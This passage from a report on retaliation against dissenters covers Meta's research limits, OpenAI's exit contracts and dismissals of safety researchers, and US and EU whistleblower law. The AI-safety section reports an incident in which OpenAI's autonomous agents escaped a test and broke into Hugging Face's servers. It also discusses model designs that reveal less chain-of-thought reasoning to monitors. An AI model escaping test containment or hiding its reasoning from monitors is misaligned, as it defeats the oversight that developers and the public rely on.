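A company that fears leaks can punish the people responsible, or it can stop collecting embarrassing data and have no need to dismiss anyone. In their written statements, neither Sattizahn nor Savage mentions Meta firing a researcher over a finding.

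On 15 September 2021, the day after the *Journal*'s story on teenage girls, Zuckerberg emailed senior executives to ask whether Facebook should change how it studied social issues. He wrote that Apple did not seem to study such problems and that this had worked "surprisingly well" for it. The email became public in February 2026 through a lawsuit in which New Mexico accuses Meta of misleading people about its products' safety. 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* treats the email as a proposal to cut research, but in the passages The Verge quotes, Zuckerberg was asking a question.

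The replies give some support to Meta. Javier Olivan, a vice-president, thought that continuing the research was the responsible thing to do, but suggested limiting it to problems clearly linked to the company's products. Another executive, David Ginsberg, largely agreed. Guy Rosen, who worked on platform safety, then listed options ranging from bringing sensitive research under central control to disbanding the teams and hiring outsiders when necessary. The executives recommended central control, which would make it easier to restrict who saw the results.

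That October, Zuckerberg promised staff in *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony* that research would continue. He also warned that attacking companies for studying their own effects taught them it was "safer not to look at all".

Sattizahn and Savage both said that restrictions tightened after Haugen's disclosures. Savage doubted that the reports she wrote in early 2022 would have passed review a year later. The removal of Sattizahn's questions fits the mechanism best, because Meta had been collecting that data and stopped once it saw the answers. The law may also have discouraged Meta from finding out how many underage children used its headsets. Savage said that Meta had deliberately avoided gathering this information. She said that acknowledging these children would have obliged Meta to remove them under an American law on children's online privacy, and so to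 report fewer users.

Other evidence suggests that there was no general halt to this research. Meta gave Savage her role the year after the leak, and Sattizahn's surveys of harm in virtual reality also came after it. In 2023 outside academics published four studies of the 2020 American election using Meta's data. Meta said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that it had no power to restrict their findings. Michael Wagner, who observed the project independently, told Tech Policy Press that the work was trustworthy but that its independence had depended on Meta's permission. The project began in 2020, before the leak, so it reveals little about what research Meta was willing to start afterwards.

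If the school districts are right, Facebook ended its Project Mercury study before Haugen's disclosures, so the disclosures cannot have been the cause. But they may have strengthened an existing reluctance to collect damaging evidence.

A list of the studies Meta's researchers proposed before and after September 2021, with the lawyers' decisions and reasons, would be a much better test of this mechanism than individual accounts. The case for it would be much weaker if Meta kept approving studies of psychological harm at the same rate, or moved Sattizahn's questions to another survey. A sharp fall in approvals, with lawyers citing the risk of disclosure, would support it.

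Stopping research this way would also distort any count of suppression. In the four-factor model, it reduces the number of worried experts, because the people who would have found the danger never learn of it and so give no warning that the company could punish. Even a fair count of dismissals could therefore make a company that avoids studying harm look more tolerant than one that studies it and argues with its researchers. Platformer's *Why these Facebook research scandals are different* reports that some Facebook employees had a similar complaint in 2021, wondering why nobody was demanding internal research from YouTube, Twitter or TikTok.

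## AI companies, 2024 to 2026: exit contracts, dismissals and resignations

Meta's lawyers could restrict what its researchers studied, but researchers who left could still tell Congress what the company had stopped them from studying. Until May 2024, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it and threatened to cancel equity they had already earned if they refused.

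Much of the dissent at AI companies concerns harm that has not happened yet. Many researchers there expect the companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most economically valuable work better than people, and fear losing control of it. An engineer outside GM could take apart an ignition switch, but outsiders cannot examine a model that a company is still building, so they depend heavily on what employees tell them about the company's precautions.

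### OpenAI's exit contracts

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed the terms of OpenAI's exit agreement. It barred former employees for life from criticizing the company, and even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, according to a passage of her report quoted by Willison. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which is the stake in the company they had earned by working there long enough. That stake could be worth millions of dollars.

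OpenAI threatened to take away pay that departing staff had already earned if they didn't sign a non-disparagement agreement. Many employers instead offer extra money for signing, so staff who refuse lose nothing they already had. A Californian employment lawyer told Vox that OpenAI's threat was "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on OpenAI's governance team, quit in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly if it built AGI. He refused to sign the exit contract, and believed he was giving up equity worth millions, which he estimated at about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He was still not completely free to speak, because he had signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined.

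William Saunders, a safety researcher who had resigned that February, did sign. He told TIME in June that he might lose millions by giving the interview, although OpenAI had said by then that it did not intend to enforce the agreement.

The contract applied to critics and contented employees alike, so OpenAI did not have to single anyone out. In the four-factor model, it reduced the share of worried experts who spoke publicly. A count of dismissals would have missed this effect, and former employees who followed the agreement could not have explained their silence. How many people the contract silenced is unclear, since some may have signed without noticing the clause and others may have had no criticism to make.

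OpenAI reversed the policy within days of the Vox report. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, in a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. OpenAI later released former employees from the promise, unless the company had made the same promise to them.

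Vox then published leaked papers that Altman had signed in April 2023. They set up the company that handled OpenAI's equity and gave it very broad powers over that equity. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* takes the documents as a sign that Altman did know. His signature shows he had the chance to know, but executives sign many documents they have not read closely. Altman's point that OpenAI had never taken back any equity is a weak defence, because the threat could keep people quiet even if the company never carried it out.

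OpenAI employees also faced limits on what they could publish while still at the company. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on research into the risks of AGI, and told Fortune (2024) that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. Miles Brundage, a senior policy adviser, gave limits on publishing as one reason for leaving in October 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Their accounts resemble those of Google's researchers in 2020, but neither man accused OpenAI of punishing him for a particular paper.

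### "Right to Warn" and the complaint to the SEC

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published an open letter. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- Companies should not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity.
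- They should set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- They should let employees discuss risks in public, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
- They should not retaliate against employees who reveal confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The letter argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough, because it mainly covers illegal conduct and many of the risks were not yet regulated. All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, whereas Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind, signed under his own name. With so few people the difference could be chance, but it suggests the OpenAI employees expected trouble.

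The fourth principle was the most contentious because it would sometimes allow employees to break a promise of confidentiality. Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, tried to limit it by separating trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy a system, from other confidential information. A record of an internal argument about safety, for example, might embarrass the company but would not help a competitor copy its system. This distinction is useful but does not cover every case. If a new model is dangerous because of its design, fully explaining the danger may reveal that design.

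Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, objected that safety staff could not work effectively unless colleagues trusted them to keep information confidential. The argument is serious because engineers who expect a leak may stop telling safety researchers about problems. But it depends on managers acting on what those researchers report.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories gave few details of the recklessness they alleged. The confidentiality agreements they were protesting could explain the lack of detail, which left readers unable to judge whether OpenAI had been reckless. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

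In July 2024, whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to whistleblower rewards. Such terms would be more serious than a ban on public criticism, because they would also keep safety concerns from officials who could investigate them in private. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

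A senator wrote to Altman in August asking for records of changes to the agreements and of any SEC investigation, according to a summary by Longterm Wiki. In another letter, members of the U.S. Senate asked OpenAI to describe its reporting channels and say who received the reports. The SEC has not publicly determined whether the agreements were unlawful.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner

Leopold Aschenbrenner belonged to OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI more capable than themselves. OpenAI dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 after an internal investigation, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. The company accused them of leaking information but did not say publicly what the information was.

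Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI #8* includes Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal from OpenAI. Aschenbrenner says he wrote a memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. After a security incident, he sent the memo to members of the board, and the personnel department gave him a warning for it. A company lawyer later questioned him about his views and his loyalty, and OpenAI then dismissed him. He says the company told him the memo was a major reason it dismissed him instead of giving him another warning.

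The alleged leak was a document of safety ideas that Aschenbrenner had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He called it harmless and said staff often shared such documents. OpenAI told *The New York Times* that his warnings about security had not led to his dismissal, and that it disagreed with much of what he had since said about the company.

If Aschenbrenner's report of the conversation is accurate, it is stronger evidence than suspicious timing, because OpenAI gave the warning as a reason for firing him. But no record of the conversation is public. Applying the double-standard test would require knowing whether OpenAI had tolerated colleagues who sent similar documents to outsiders.

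OpenAI's internal politics are another possible explanation. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and about 95 per cent of staff signed a letter demanding his return. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* noted that Aschenbrenner apparently did not sign. He was also an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had helped to remove Altman. Managers might have distrusted Aschenbrenner even if he had never written about security.

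Other employees had warned OpenAI's management and board about weak internal security, some of them before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years* mentions no penalty. If there was none, warning about security was not enough to get someone dismissed. OpenAI replied that it kept its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls.

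### Disputes at Figure AI and in OpenAI's policy team

Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, a Californian company that builds humanoid robots. In a lawsuit filed in November 2025, he alleged that Figure had dismissed him that September, days after his most direct and best-documented safety complaints. He said he had warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull and that a malfunctioning robot had gashed a steel refrigerator door. He also alleged that the company had gutted a safety plan after showing it to investors. Figure said it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations were false.

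A court could test much of this. Engineers can measure how hard a robot strikes, and Figure's appraisals of Gruendel from before his complaints would show whether the company was already dissatisfied with him. If it was not, its explanation would look like a pretext.

OpenAI's dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister, a vice-president who led its product policy team, is harder to assess. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that she had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content, and worried about its protections for children. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026 after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination. She called the accusation absolutely false. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

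The accusation against Beiermeister was unrelated to the product she had criticised, and it could be true even if her criticism was sound. To judge whether it was a pretext, an outsider would need to see the complaint and know when the colleague made it and how OpenAI had handled similar complaints against executives who supported the adult mode.

### The July letter and Jacob Coxon's resignation

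In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's autonomous AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. This account comes from a letter by twenty House Democrats that cites *The New York Times*, as reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). As with Ed Pierson's warning at Boeing, managers rejected the warning but are not known to have penalized the people who gave it.

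After the hack, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for an international effort to pace AI development so that safety research could keep up. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on OpenAI's safety team, later put the number of signatories at 1,386, which she guessed was 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at the leading companies.

Wang is the only signatory whom OpenAI later dismissed, according to published reports, and nobody has produced evidence that signing was the reason. So many OpenAI staff signed that more cases would probably have come to light if the company had been punishing people simply for signing. Altman also endorsed pacing in September. However, Wang was more prominent than most signatories because, according to a letter she later wrote with two colleagues, she had coined the term "pacing". Smaller penalties, such as the missed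 raises that Boeing employees described, would not be visible from outside the company.

In late August METR, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, published a detailed report on the Hugging Face hack. The report alarmed Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Days later he resigned publicly, warning that some people building AI thought there was a real chance it would kill everyone. His warning spread widely and drew lawmakers' attention.

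Anthropic did not treat Coxon as an enemy after he resigned. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, soon endorsed pacing the most advanced AI research, as did Altman, and Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators more access. A theory of suppression would predict the opposite, although a company risks little by agreeing with a critic who has already left. Because Coxon resigned, Anthropic never had to decide whether to keep employing him after such a warning. General Electric did not face that decision in 1976 either, because three of its nuclear engineers resigned as they went public.

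### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI did have to make such a decision a few weeks later, about Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Wang, three safety employees who had criticised it openly and stayed. Their main concern was the chain of thought, the reasoning that many AI models write out before they answer. Researchers read it for signs that a model plans to misbehave, and investigators used it to work out what the agents had done at Hugging Face.

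Some AI companies were considering designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety research organisation Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni shared it in an internal discussion channel whose members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

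Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the hack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the records, so Korbak had a work-related reason to talk to him. They talked over OpenAI's internal messaging system and Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began investigating the leak. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* report reprinted by Hindustan Times, describes how security staff called in several employees, including the three, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see their chats with him. They found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing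 messages, which Signal deletes after a set time.

A week later, OpenAI called the three researchers to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the article.

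The three researchers described their dismissals in posts on 8 October and later to the *Journal*.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports being given | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with METR, an outside party, through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job; he believes the cause was months of warnings about monitoring |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to mean leaking | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
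| Wang | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked for the access to be removed nearly a year earlier; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once |

They also published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. In it, they asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside safety assessors, preserve its ability to monitor its models and let its researchers talk openly with others in the field. They also asked for clear rules on what work with outside organisations was allowed.

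OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said a thorough investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and had uncovered a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They also said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and had championed the three researchers' willingness to challenge ideas. They agreed with the recommendations but would not discuss the details, saying OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

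OpenAI later said it had found a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports OpenAI's statement that each of the three had broken policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also told the *Journal* that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

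### Whether the dismissals were suppression

OpenAI knew about the researchers' dissent. Balesni had shared Greenblatt's proposal in a channel that included the company's chief scientist and had discussed his own with a board member, and Korbak had complained internally that METR might not get enough access. All three had also expressed alarm on social media. The dispute is over whether OpenAI dismissed them because of their dissent.

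The timing partly supports OpenAI, because the researchers had been criticising the company for some time before it acted. While still working there, Korbak wrote in a post quoted by thezvi that he was quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. If managers had wanted to punish such remarks, they could have done so then. The situation changed in September with the article in The Information and the investigation that followed.

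But the article was about the kind of design that Balesni and Korbak had opposed. An investigator looking for its source would naturally begin with people who disliked the design and knew outside safety researchers, so even an honest investigation could affect dissenters most. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Balesni said that part of him hoped for an innocent explanation, a "badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

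The double-standard test suits the leak inquiry unusually well because security staff also questioned other employees. If some of them had also used Signal to discuss work with outsiders, but had not criticised the new designs and had kept their jobs, that would be strong evidence that OpenAI had punished dissent. If OpenAI had dismissed them too, or if none of the others questioned had broken the same rules, its account would be more convincing. OpenAI has not published who else it questioned, what it found or what action it took.

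OpenAI had a legitimate concern about secrecy. The design of a new model is among the most valuable things an AI company owns, and Anthropic also excluded model designs from what its staff could share with METR. If one of the researchers had revealed Astra's design, OpenAI could reasonably have dismissed that person, even if their views on safety were sound. Under the "but-for" standard, the question would be whether OpenAI would have dismissed anyone who did the same.

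The use of disappearing messages does not show whether such a leak occurred. Korbak called them a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, and they protect a conversation if someone steals a phone. They also prevent an employer from checking what its staff told an outsider, and once Signal had deleted these messages, neither OpenAI nor the researchers could use them as proof. A company might lose trust in someone over the missing record alone, but then the fair accusation would be that they used an unapproved channel, and OpenAI says there was more to the case.

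Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, thought the reasons given to the three researchers were "probably pretextual" because they were weak and differed from person to person, although OpenAI dismissed all three at the same moment. The differing reasons and simultaneous dismissals do not establish pretext, since one investigation can find different violations by different people, and an employer may hold simultaneous meetings so that nobody can warn the others or delete files.

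Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email, but a company spokeswoman told the *Journal* that OpenAI did not have a problem with the access itself. Both statements could be true if OpenAI objected to something she did with the information. Wang says she did not share the contents of the email she had opened, and OpenAI has not publicly accused her of doing so.

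The way OpenAI explained the dismissals counts against it more than the differences between the reasons it gave. The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled. Korbak says nobody told him what he had said to METR that was wrong, or when he had said it. Balesni publicly invited the company to put its concerns in writing. Privacy does not explain keeping the charges from the employees themselves, though it is a good reason not to discuss their conduct with journalists. A written charge would have let the three researchers answer it and made it harder for OpenAI to change its reasons later.

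OpenAI's agreement with the letter's recommendations makes a motive for suppression less obvious, but the company had little to lose by agreeing, so its conduct is better evidence. The researchers feared that it would use their dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. Instead, thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that it signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors on 16 November. All three researchers say the new terms fall short of the access Altman had promised.

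Wang argued that the three researchers were "not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances", in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). In both their case and Aschenbrenner's, OpenAI investigated a leak, questioned safety researchers about their contacts with outsiders and dismissed them for reasons they disputed. Girish Sastry, a former employee, accused the company of repeatedly giving vague explanations and waiting for people to forget.

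This pattern makes OpenAI's denials less persuasive, but it also has an innocent explanation. Safety researchers at AI companies often work with outside organisations because they share a field and publish together. This gives them more opportunities than most engineers to break a confidentiality rule, so a company that enforced its rules evenly might still dismiss a disproportionate number of them. Comparing the number of leak investigations with the number of dismissals, for safety staff and for everyone else, would help to separate the two explanations, but only OpenAI has those figures.

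The evidence gives good reason to suspect retaliation but does not establish it. A leak, an unfair investigation and a deliberate attempt to remove critics would each fit most of the published facts, and more than one could be true. For example, a manager might have welcomed a genuine violation by someone who had become troublesome.

The dismissals can discourage dissent whatever OpenAI's motive was. Korbak said former colleagues told him they were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he has an interest in the dispute, but the fear would be reasonable, because an employee who doesn't know what the three researchers did wrong cannot tell which conversations are safe. OpenAI could have reduced that fear without discussing anyone's conduct by publishing clear rules on contact with outside evaluators.

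### Attempts to get answers from OpenAI

On 29 October the House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent OpenAI eleven sets of questions about the dismissals and its security problems. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to dismiss them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. Casar wanted answers by 13 November, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any. His party was in the minority in the House, so OpenAI could refuse to answer.

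A lawsuit filed by California on 16 November may produce more documents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the Hugging Face attack resulted from an internal culture that put growth and speed before safety. It also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with the problem, and that the state was singling it out over something every major AI laboratory had found.

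The state's claims concern unsafe testing and misleading statements to the public, so the court may never need to decide why OpenAI dismissed the researchers. But two of them had helped investigate the attack, so if the case goes ahead, internal messages about that investigation could show what managers thought of Korbak's and Balesni's contacts with METR before The Information published its article. Managers may have complained about leaked designs, which would support OpenAI's account, or about the researchers' safety advocacy, which would support theirs.

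## How often dissenters are punished, and what laws protect them

To estimate how often employers punish people who raise concerns, researchers have surveyed whole workforces and interviewed known whistleblowers. In the surveys, about a third of the people identified as the source of a report perceived threats or reprisals. Most of the whistleblowers interviewed had lost their jobs.

### Surveys of whole workforces

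The longest series of surveys comes from the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which hears appeals from US government employees. In 1980 the board asked employees who had reported illegal or wasteful activity, and whose identities had become known, what happened to them. Fifty-five per cent believed nothing had happened as a result, and about 11 per cent said they had received credit, according to the MSPB's *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984).

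In 1992, more than 13,000 employees responded, and a larger share than before told the MSPB that they had suffered reprisals. A later MSPB report, *Blowing the Whistle*, found that about one in three identified whistleblowers had perceived threats or reprisals in 1992, and that the proportion was similar in 2010.

Some published rates are far lower. Whistleblowers Blog's *Growing number of federal employees report an increase in discrimination* gives the board's rates of perceived reprisal as 8.1 per cent in 2010 and 14.3 per cent in 2016. About a third of identified whistleblowers perceived threats or reprisals in 2010, so these lower figures are probably shares of all employees, most of whom had reported nothing.

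The management researchers Janet Near and Marcia Miceli did much of the early statistical work on whistleblowing, partly with the board's data. In *Whistle-Blowing* (1996), they asked whether it is a myth that most whistleblowers suffer retaliation. By the board's figures, most do not. But the board surveys current employees, so it misses people whose agencies have dismissed them. It also relies on employees' beliefs about why they were penalized, which may be wrong.

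### Interviews with known whistleblowers

The sociologists Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe found much harsher treatment in a study whose main results were published in 1999. It covered 394 whistleblowers and 218 people who had seen wrongdoing and kept silent. Among whistleblowers who reported only inside the organisation, 69 per cent said their employer had fired them or forced them to resign or retire. About 84 per cent of those who reported outside it said the same.

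Rothschild explained in *Whistleblowing is bound to increase* (India Environment Portal, 2005) how they found these people. In the early 1990s, *Parade* magazine printed the telephone number of a support service for whistleblowers, which then received nearly 1,000 calls. The callers became the basis of the sample. It probably underrepresents whistleblowers whose managers had thanked them, who had little reason to call.

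Rothschild and Miethe's 69 per cent could accurately describe their sample and still be a poor estimate of the risk to the average person who reports a problem. Suppose 1,000 people report wrongdoing and their employers dismiss 30 of them, or 3 per cent. If 20 of those 30 call a helpline, and so do 10 of the other 970, a researcher who interviews the 30 callers will find that 20 of them, or 67 per cent, lost their jobs.

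The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found a similar rate in another unusual group when they studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 for *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 17 per cent of the cases. Of the employees whose names became known, 82 per cent said the company had dismissed them, pushed them into quitting or significantly changed their duties. The frauds they exposed became public scandals, so they had done their companies far more damage than most whistleblowers do.

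The workforce surveys are more useful to an engineer who wants to tell a manager about a faulty part, while the interviews and the fraud study are more useful to someone about to expose a hazard that the company's main product depends on. Most of the dissenters in the earlier cases were in the second position.

### What predicts retaliation

*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples totaling 18,781 people, and concluded that the whistleblower's circumstances may be the best predictor of retaliation. This gives some reason to doubt managers who say they punished a dissenter only for being difficult, although personality is hard to measure in a survey.

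*Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers*, a study at an American military base, found that both men and women reported more retaliation when they lacked support from other people. Men were also more likely to report retaliation if they had little power in the organisation, and women if the wrongdoing was serious or affected them directly.

*Whistle-blowers face retaliation* describes a study that Miceli co-wrote, in which about 8 per cent of respondents said they had experienced retaliation. Retaliation was more likely when stopping the wrongdoing would hurt the company's performance, when the wrongdoing harmed the public and when the company had not resolved the complaint. The first two conditions can easily apply when someone warns about a dangerous product. Anonymous whistleblowers also fared worse, possibly because managers saw them as disloyal.

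Reporting outside the organisation is another recurring predictor of retaliation, as in Rothschild and Miethe's sample, but it is also partly a result of it. At the military base, women who had suffered retaliation were more likely to report again through outside channels. Some of the 84 per cent may have gone to a regulator or newspaper because their employer had already started to punish them.

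Miceli, Near and Dworkin write in *A Word to the Wise* that the evidence strongly suggests threats fail to deter many whistleblowers and drive some of them to the media. They cite the tobacco researcher Jeffrey Wigand, but he is an imperfect example because he said fear for his family had kept him quiet for years.

None of these studies measured an industry's monopoly on expertise or the public challenge it faced. Many surveyed only one employer, so they could not compare industries. Miceli's finding about company performance fits the idea that organisations punish dissent that threatens them, but it does not show whether a protest movement makes them more likely to do so. To find out, researchers would have to ask employees in several industries the same questions, and separately record how much outside pressure each industry faced and where its trusted experts worked.

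Surveys of environmental scientists are a little more informative because they compare types of workplace. In 1995, Wilson and Barnes asked Australian scientists only whether speaking out might damage a career. *Consequences of information suppression in ecological and conservation sciences* (Driscoll and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey that asked Australian ecologists about their own experience. Undue interference by an employer was reported by 34 per cent of those in government, 30 per cent in industry and 5 per cent in universities.

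People who had suffered interference may have been more willing to respond, so the true rates could be lower. That bias is harder to use as an explanation for the gap between universities and other workplaces. The gap supports Martin's explanation of why his collection includes so many academics.

### American protection, one industry at a time

No general federal law protects whistleblowers in private companies. Congress has instead passed separate laws for particular industries, often after a scandal or disaster:

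- Nuclear power got its law in 1978. It originally covered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licensees and their contractors, and in 1992 Congress extended it to the Energy Department's contractors and to complaints made inside a company.
- A law of 2000 covered airlines and their contractors. Congress added aircraft manufacturers such as Boeing in 2020, after the two 737 MAX crashes.
- The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the Enron accounting scandal, covers public companies. It protects reports of fraud and breaches of securities rules, so an employee worried about a dangerous product may have to argue that the company misled its shareholders.
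- Carmakers came under a similar law in 2012. Courtland Kelley had sued General Motors nine years earlier under Michigan's law.

The aviation law also makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee only has to show that the warning was a contributing factor in the penalty. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have imposed the same penalty without the warning. This moves most of the burden to the company, compared with the ordinary "but-for" standard, and the company holds the records of how it treated other employees.

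State laws fill some of the gaps. California's is the most important for AI companies, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, because most leading developers have their headquarters there. It protects employees who report a violation of any law or regulation to the government or inside the company.

### Whether the laws reduce retaliation

The evidence that these laws prevent retaliation is weak. Congress first protected federal whistleblowers in 1978, but later found that the law had not kept them safe from reprisals, according to the GAO. It passed a stronger law in 1989, but the board's next survey, in 1992, found more claims of reprisal than before. Congress strengthened the law again in 2012. Perceived reprisal still rose between 2010 and 2016, and about 30 per cent of federal employees said in 2017 that they feared retaliation, according to POGO's *Caught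 Between Conscience and Career*.

This does not show that the laws failed. A new law may lead people to report more serious wrongdoing, which is riskier, or to recognise a bad appraisal as retaliation. Without a comparable group of employees who were not covered, nobody can tell how much retaliation there would have been if the law had not passed.

The laws have helped some people after they were punished. William Marcus, the toxicologist at the Environmental Protection Agency, got his job back under an order issued about two years after the agency dismissed him. But the 1992 law did not prevent the reprisals by Energy Department contractors that auditors reported in 2016.

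Enforcement can also weaken while the law stays the same. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rewards people whose information leads to large penalties, and it bans contracts that stop people from contacting it. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), by Debevoise, a law firm that advises companies, reports that the SEC now puts less emphasis on enforcing that ban. The SEC's rewards fell steeply to $60 million in the 2025 financial year.

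There is better evidence that rewards encourage people to come forward. Under a law against defrauding the government, a whistleblower can receive part of the money recovered, and many such cases concern health care. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14 per cent elsewhere. But rewards compensate people for the risk of retaliation without making retaliation less likely. They also come out of fines, so they do little for someone who warns about a danger that breaks no law.

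### Dangers that break no law

Many of the warnings in the earlier cases concerned legal products. Selling cigarettes was legal whether or not they were addictive, so a law that protects only reports of violations would have given Victor DeNoble little help.

The "Right to Warn" letter pointed out that AI has the same problem. LawAI gives the example of a tester who finds that a model, with a little manipulation, will give effective help to someone making biological weapons. If the company releases the model anyway without breaking any rule, California's general whistleblower law does not protect the tester who tells the government.

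Some laws avoid this by protecting warnings about danger itself. Illinois protects employees who believe in good faith that their employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to health or safety, and the law for federal employees uses a similar phrase. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that courts have not read those words as requiring a catastrophe. Employers can fairly object that the phrase leaves room for argument, but a list of forbidden dangers would leave out the ones nobody has thought of yet, and finding those is a large part of AI safety staff's job.

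### California's SB 53 and the EU rules

California's SB 53, which regulates the most advanced AI models and took effect in January 2026, gives whistleblowers narrow protection. It covers warnings about dangers that break no law only if the risk is catastrophic, meaning it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It also protects reports that a developer has broken SB 53 itself. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

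SB 53 protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices the danger would have to rely on the state's general law. The threshold of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage is also hard to apply in advance. Before the Hugging Face attack in July, an employee could have believed that OpenAI's agents might escape from a test without having reason to expect harm on that scale.

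In the European Union, a 2019 directive protects people who report breaches of many EU laws, and since 2 August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act. That act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk can be a breach. Under the directive, once a whistleblower shows that a penalty followed a report, the employer must prove that the penalty was not retaliation.

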